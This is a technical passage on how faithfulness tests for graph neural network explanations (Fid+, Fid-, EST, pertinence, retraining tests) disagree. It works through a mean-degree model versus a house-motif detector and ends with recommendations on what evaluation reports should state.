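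Fid- fails when only the green node remains, because there are no red or blue nodes to count. The extractor treats this as a tie and selects the green node, so the prediction doesn't change and Fid- is perfect. Fid+ can fail because the classifier relies on the green node as a code, so deleting it may change the prediction. The node then looks important even though it contains no information about the label.

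The last row shows the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), which the paper proposes. EST looks for the largest change in output over all graphs that contain the explanation and lie within the original graph:

$$\text{EST}(G_S, G) = \max_{G_S \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\left(f(G), f(G')\right)$$

Here $d$ measures how far apart two outputs are. Checking every such $G'$ is infeasible, so the implementation samples a fixed number of them. In the paper, the rejection rate on RBGV rose to about 65% with more samples.

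A test that rejected everything would score 100% in this table, so EST's rejection rate on good explanations also matters. When GSAT was trained normally on the digits, its explanations mostly covered the digit, and EST rejected only 2.4% of them. But because EST uses the worst case, a single out-of-distribution graph can make it reject a faithful explanation. The paper's reason for accepting this risk is that approving an unfaithful explanation would be worse.

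None of the sufficiency tests penalises an explanation for being too large. On the movie reviews, normally trained GSAT returned the whole sentence as its explanation, and Fid-, robust Fid- and EST all rejected 0% of these explanations.

Misleading explanations also arose in normal training, without the extra loss term. One model, SMGNN, classified 87% of the digits correctly while highlighting background pixels. EST rejected 99.5% of its explanations, robust Fid- rejected 95.5% and Fid- rejected 68.9%. On the movie reviews, a model limited to very small explanations highlighted punctuation and common words such as "the". EST rejected about half of its explanations, Fid- rejected 38% and robust Fid- rejected 14%.

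These rejection rates may not apply to post-hoc explainers. The extractor and classifier in a self-explainable GNN can learn a shared code during training, whereas a post-hoc explainer works on a model that is already trained. Even so, the experiment is strong evidence that an explanation can score well on a common faithfulness metric without being faithful.

The paper also gives a concrete argument against choosing tests by their agreement with recall. It describes models trained with the same method to return explanations very close to human annotations while also relying on other attributes of the input. These explanations would have high recall, so a test that approved them would score better in any comparison based on recall.

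### Disagreement without measurement error

Tests can disagree even when they all work as intended. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write a faithfulness score in a general form:

$$\text{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\left[\ell(\omega)\right]$$

Here $e$ is the explanation and $\omega$ is one comparison between the original input and an altered one. The distribution $\nu$ determines which alterations to try, $\ell$ determines which response by the model counts in the explanation's favour, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the results, usually by averaging. Eight existing criteria fit this form, including comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which have the same formulas as Fid+ and Fid-.

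Most graph tests also fit this pattern. Ordinary and robust Fid- differ only in the alterations they use, since both give a better score when the model's output stays the same. Retraining tests don't fit because they change the model.

Shanklin and colleagues then construct a model with four input features for which a different explanation scores best on each of three criteria. The model's output is 1 when all four features are present. Removing them one at a time lowers the output by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. The output is 0.05 with only features 1 and 2, 0.35 with only 2 and 3, and 0.30 with only 3 and 4. Infidelity, the third criterion, is the average squared error of the explainer's scores as predictions of how much the output will fall.

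| Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Fid- (low is good) | Fid+ (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

The first explainer exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, yet it has the worst Fid- and Fid+ scores. Features 1 and 2 have the largest individual effects, but keeping only those two leaves almost none of the output. We know the model's output for every input here, so the criteria disagree because they measure different properties of an explanation, not because of unfamiliar inputs or sampling error.

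Azzolin and colleagues reach a similar result for graphs. They write sufficiency and necessity as the average change in output over a chosen distribution of altered graphs, and prove that changing this distribution can move a score across its entire range for some models and graphs. In their experiment, CIGA, a GNN designed to cope with shifts in the data, had the lowest sufficiency of three models (65 out of 100) on graphs like those in training, but the highest (85) on graphs with a shifted distribution. When they altered the shifted graphs only by deleting edges, LECI, another of the three, scored 88 to CIGA's 86, a difference within the margins of error.

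A useful faithfulness test has to specify which changes to the graph to try and how much the output may change, and demanding perfect faithfulness doesn't remove that need. An explanation is strictly sufficient if no change outside it affects the output. Some GNNs are injective, meaning that they give different graphs different representations. In such a model, any change that can reach the prediction alters the output, so the only strictly sufficient explanation is the entire part of the graph that can influence the prediction. Azzolin and colleagues therefore call perfectly faithful explanations of these models uninformative.

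Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of the explanation should guide these decisions. Their main case is the notice American lenders must send when they refuse credit, which has to state the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by Shapley value. In one example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

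Shapley values split the joint effect of credit history and credit use into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. The notice therefore leaves out the most useful information if its purpose is to help applicants find errors in their records. Shapley values are easier to defend when the purpose is to divide responsibility for the refusal among the factors.

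When graph tests disagree, we can sometimes use the same reasoning to choose between them. A chemist needs a necessity test such as Fid+ to find which group to remove from a molecule to make it safe, but a sufficiency test to find a fragment that is enough to predict mutagenicity in other molecules.

It doesn't justify every disagreement, though. The GNN that Wu and colleagues trained on TR3 classified many different fragments as cycles. If it did so only because the fragments were unfamiliar, the fragments' Fid- scores would be poor evidence of how it classifies full graphs, whatever the purpose of the explanation. Shanklin and colleagues allow for errors of this kind, but attribute most of the differences among their eight criteria to the criteria measuring different things. Measurement error probably accounts for a larger share of the differences in graph tests, because deleting a few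 edges can produce an input unlike anything in training.

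## A worked case: one explanation under every test

Suppose a model classifies a graph as "house" when its mean degree is above 2.04 and as "cycle" otherwise, without checking for a motif. Fontanesi and colleagues found evidence that one trained architecture follows such a rule on BA-2Motifs, but the case below is an illustrative calculation, not an experiment.

The input graph has 25 nodes and 26 edges: a tree of 20 nodes with 19 edges, a house with six edges, and one edge that joins the two. Its mean degree is 2 × 26/25 = 2.08, so the model predicts "house". An explainer returns the six edges of the house. To keep the scores simple, the model assigns its prediction a probability of 1. For comparison, a second model, the house detector, reliably predicts "house" whenever a graph contains a complete house, even if that graph is a fragment of a larger one.

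### Recall and fidelity

The explanation has perfect recall and precision. A faithful explainer of the mean-degree model would score all 26 edges equally, so its expected recall would be only 0.23.

For Fid-, the evaluator keeps only the house. If the evaluator also removes the other 20 nodes, the mean degree is 12/5 = 2.40, the model still predicts "house", and Fid- is 0, the best value. If those nodes stay as isolated nodes, the mean degree is 12/25 = 0.48, the prediction changes, and Fid- is 1, the worst value. For Fid+, the evaluator deletes the six house edges, which leaves 20 edges and a mean degree of 40/25 = 1.60 (or 40/21 = 1.90 without the isolated nodes), so Fid+ is 1 either way. The characterization score is therefore 1 if the software removes isolated nodes and 0 if it keeps them.

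As with the edge-counting model, the high Fid+ is no evidence that the model relies on the house, because deleting any six edges and keeping all nodes also gives 1.60. A control that deletes six random edges reveals this, but it separates the mean-degree model from the house detector poorly because it breaks the house 83% of the time. For the house detector, the planted motif therefore scores 1 and the control 0.83, while for the mean-degree model both score 1. Drawing the six control edges from outside the explanation separates the models much better, because deleting those edges always changes the mean-degree model's answer and never changes the house detector's.

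When Fid- is computed with isolated nodes dropped, a control can even mislead. Any other connected subgraph with six edges contains at most one cycle, so it has no more edges than nodes and a mean degree of at most 2. The model predicts "cycle" for all of these controls and "house" only for the house, which makes the explanation look uniquely sufficient.

This happens because the number of independent cycles in a connected graph is the number of edges minus the number of nodes, plus one. The input has 26 − 25 + 1 = 2, and both lie in the house. For connected graphs with fewer than 50 nodes, a mean degree above 2.04 is equivalent to having at least two independent cycles. The explanation therefore includes the cycles that matter on connected graphs, but it wrongly suggests that the model needs a house. The model would give the same answer for a connected 25-node graph with two separate triangles.

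### Generation and retraining

With an ideal generator, the house scores 1 and six edges from the tree score about 0.5 under either model, so the generation-based test can't distinguish between the models.

Training a new network from scratch can't either, because it doesn't involve the original model. Removing the planted motif from every graph leaves 20 edges in both classes (26 − 6 and 25 − 5), so the new network can do no better than chance, which makes the motif look essential. Removing six random edges from every graph instead preserves the difference in edge counts, so the new network can still classify every graph.

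### Small changes

Deleting any one of the 20 edges outside the house, with all nodes kept, lowers the mean degree to 50/25 = 2.00, and the mean-degree model predicts "cycle". SimOAR with one deletion therefore gives its explanation a score of 0. The house detector's prediction never changes, so its explanation scores 1. At the usual rates, robust Fid+ is 0.47 for both models, but robust Fid- is 0.88 for the mean-degree model and 0 for the house detector.

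Deleting a leaf, a node with only one edge, doesn't change the mean-degree model's answer, because it leaves 25 edges on 24 nodes, a mean degree of 50/24, or about 2.08. Pruning the entire tree leaf by leaf would only raise the mean degree, which would reach 2.40 when just the house remained. An edge-deletion test is therefore much weaker if the software also drops isolated nodes. If 13 of the 20 outside edges end in a leaf, the SimOAR score rises from 0 to 0.65.

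We can attribute the changed answer to mean degree here because we know the model's rule. With an unknown model, the result would be less conclusive, because deleting a tree edge splits the graph and an imperfect house detector might fail on disconnected graphs. The cycle graph described earlier, with one extra edge in its base, avoids this problem because it is connected. It contains no house, yet the mean-degree model classifies it as "house".

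### A score with a built-in random control

Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, build the comparison with random deletions into their score. They delete edges in the explainer's order until the prediction changes, up to a limit of 100. The number of deletions, $K$, is the explanation's effective compactness, and a low value is good. Pertinence then measures how often the explainer's order lowers the output more than a random order does:

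$$\text{Pertinence} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\left[C(k) < C_j(k)\right]$$

Here $C(k)$ is the model's output after $k$ deletions in the explainer's order, and $C_j(k)$ is the output after $k$ deletions in the $j$-th of $N$ random orders. Nerini and colleagues apply this calculation to predictions about nodes and edges, but it also works for a whole graph.

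For the mean-degree model, deleting any single edge changes the answer, so effective compactness is 1, the best possible value. Pertinence is 0 because every comparison is a tie and ties count as failures. Under the guidelines in the paper's appendix, any score below 0.5 counts as worse than random and is grounds for rejection. The main text notes, though, that ties can push the score below 0.5, and in this case the explainer's order is exactly as good as a random one.

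For the house detector, the first deletion also changes the answer, but a random order starts with an edge outside the house in only 20 of 26 cases, so pertinence is 0.77. If the same house were part of a 12-edge graph, a perfect ranking would score only 0.5 and fall below the recommended threshold of 0.6. A fixed threshold is therefore risky when the motif makes up much of the graph.

### The cycle graph

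A cycle graph has 25 edges on 25 nodes, so its mean degree is 2.00 and both models predict "cycle". No deletion can change this prediction, because every subgraph has at most as many edges as nodes and none contains a house. Any explanation, even an empty one, therefore gets a perfect Fid- of 0 and a perfect SimOAR score of 1, but a Fid+ of 0.

The generation-based test has a different problem, because its generator can turn the planted cycle into a house, which is a five-node cycle with one extra edge. An ideal generator that can add edges between the explanation's nodes does this about half the time, so the complete motif scores 0.5, no better than a few edges from the tree. The generator of Wu and colleagues would do worse if, as they describe, it adds edges only between the explanation's nodes, because any edge it added to the five-node cycle would create a house.

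Adding edges elsewhere is more informative, and Fang and colleagues allow it in their original definition of robustness. One extra edge outside the cycle raises the mean degree to 2.08 and changes the mean-degree model's answer. The house detector's answer changes only if the added edges complete a house, which takes at least two edges.

The table collects the results. Numbers followed by an answer are mean degrees.

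| Test | House graph, mean-degree model | House graph, house detector | Cycle graph, either model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.08, house | house | 2.00, cycle |
| Recall of the motif | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Keep the motif and its 5 nodes | 2.40, house | house | 2.00, cycle |
| Keep the motif and all 25 nodes | 0.48, cycle | house | 0.40, cycle |
| Delete the motif's edges | 1.60, cycle | cycle | 1.60, cycle |
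| Delete six edges outside the motif | 1.60, cycle | house | 1.52, cycle |
| Complete the motif (ideal generator) | 1 | 1 | about 0.5 |
| Complete six tree edges | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| Remove every motif and retrain | chance | chance | chance |
| Delete one edge outside the motif | 2.00, cycle | house | 1.92, cycle |
| Delete one leaf node | 2.08, house | house | 2.00, cycle |
| Robust Fid+ and Fid- | 0.47 and 0.88 | 0.47 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
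| Effective compactness | 1 | 1 | 25 |
| Pertinence | 0 | 0.77 | 0 |

### Reading disagreements between tests

With an unknown model, an evaluator sees only the scores and has to infer their cause. Each pattern of scores has several possible causes, so the next check should be one whose result would differ depending on the cause.

| Pattern | Rival causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| High recall, low fidelity | The model follows another rule; the reduced graph is unfamiliar; isolated nodes distort the readout; a second copy of the evidence remains (Fid+ only) | Keep and then drop isolated nodes; test full graphs on which the motif and the suspected shortcut indicate different classes |
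| Low recall, high fidelity | The explainer found a shortcut; the annotation is incomplete; the model predicts this class by default; any subgraph of this size would do as well | Score same-sized subgraphs from outside the explanation, separately for each class; insert the returned subgraph into graphs of another class |
| High generation score, low perturbation score | The generator adds the real evidence; the model depends on the whole graph; small changes produce unfamiliar graphs | Record which deletions change the prediction; group the completed graphs by whether they contain the suspected evidence |
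| Low generation score, high perturbation score | The model predicts this class by default; the fragment fits several classes; the changes are too small to destroy the evidence; the generator is poor | Score an empty explanation with both tests; delete more edges |

When recall is high and fidelity low, unfamiliar graphs are only one possible cause. In GInX-Eval, Amara and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to unfamiliar graphs when they delete uninformative edges without fine-tuning, but the same inference would be wrong for the mean-degree model. Deleting one tree edge from every graph turns all of that model's "house" answers into "cycle" and cuts its accuracy from 100% to 50%, because it applies its usual rule to one edge fewer.

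An explanation can easily get low recall and high fidelity by accident. On the house graph, six edges from the tree have a recall of 0 and a Fid+ of 1 under the mean-degree model. Someone who saw only those two numbers might conclude that the explainer had found a shortcut in those six edges. The control with other outside edges would also score 1, showing that the edges' location doesn't matter.

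The mean-degree model and the chlorine example both combine a high generation score with a lower perturbation score, but for different reasons. In the chlorine example, the generator supplies the amino group that the model uses. A perturbation test can distinguish the two cases if the evaluator records which edges each sample deleted. In the chlorine example, the prediction changes only when a deletion hits the amino group, whereas for the mean-degree model, all edges outside the explanation matter equally. Equal effects could also mean that the model reacts badly to any damaged graph, so the evaluator should then try changes that keep the graph connected, such as deleting leaf nodes or moving an edge.

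### What to report

Most of the contradictory results in this case come from choices that papers often leave out. A report on an explainer should state:

- the question, meaning whether the score is about the label rule, the model's decision process or what convinces people;
- the model, with its architecture, readout, accuracy for each class and answers on graphs that separate the likely rules;
- the size budget, and how the evaluator broke ties in the ranking;
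- the removal method, including whether it removes edges or nodes, what happens to isolated nodes, and whether the model recomputes its weights;
- the output read (label, probability or logit), for which class, and whether the score keeps the sign of the change;
- the controls, with their scores beside those of the explainers;
- the number of graphs, training runs, explainer runs and random perturbations, with the spread across each.

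On the question, Nerini and colleagues are explicit: they score only faithfulness to the model and leave checks against domain knowledge to later work.

Overall accuracy is a weak check on a model. Di Mauro and colleagues excluded their classifiers for one toxicity dataset, on which always guessing the larger class is right 83.9% of the time. The classifiers' accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was only about 55%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Nerini and colleagues, by contrast, keep a regression model that explains only 31% of the variance in its target, because their scores compare explanations with the model's predictions rather than with the truth. That is reasonable for a faithfulness test, but recall against a planted pattern would mean little for such a model.

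The removal method's result can also depend on whether the evaluator deletes one or both of the directed edges that make up a connection. Deleting only one leaves the house graph with 51 directed edges, and 51/25 is exactly 2.04, so the result depends on whether the rule requires a value above 2.04 or at least 2.04.

Reports should also say how the evaluator decided when to stop sampling. Nerini and colleagues compare an explanation with 30 to 100 random orders. They stop early once the mean pertinence is more than 1.645 standard errors above or below 0.5, or once the estimate is precise enough. If the true mean were 0.5, a single check for a difference would have about a 10% chance of finding one, and repeating the check after each new order raises that chance. Using a fixed number of samples avoids this increase.

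They recommend 50 to 100 explained predictions for a first assessment and 200 to 500 before deployment, spread across classes and levels of model confidence. For a label-based score near 0.5, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points with 50 predictions and 4 with 500, so a small test can't reliably distinguish explainers with similar scores.

Testing on more graphs doesn't make up for too few training runs. In *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, Fid- rejected an average of 54% of one self-explainable model's explanations on the coloured-node dataset, with a standard deviation of 45 points. Model depth can matter as much. When Di Mauro and colleagues matched the explainer's removal operation to the evaluator's on BA-2Motifs, the combined advantage was 0.43 logits for two-layer GCNs and −0.92 for four-layer ones.

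How stable an explainer appears across repeated runs depends on how agreement is measured. Nerini and colleagues scale two sets of edge scores to length 1 and subtract half the distance between them from 1. They describe a result of 0 as completely random, but two sets of independent random weights between 0 and 1 would typically score about 0.65, so their acceptance threshold of 0.8 is less strict than it looks. By this measure GNNExplainer is very stable, at 0.96 to 0.99 for edges, whereas Di Mauro and colleagues often found only weak correlations between its rankings from different runs. The datasets differ, but both findings could hold even on the same graph if most edges had nearly equal weights, because tiny changes in those weights would reorder the ranking but barely affect the agreement score. For an explanation made of the top six edges, it is more useful to count how many of those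 six return in the next run.

Their benchmark also shows why a report should list the explainers tested. It covers eight explainers, ten tasks and about two million explanations, and they recommend Input×Gradient, which multiplies each input by its gradient. But PGExplainer and SubgraphX are missing, because the benchmark was limited to methods that score both edges and features, handle both regression and classification, and have an explicit open-source licence. The benchmark's library is proprietary, so repeating the comparison requires rebuilding the library from the published pseudocode.
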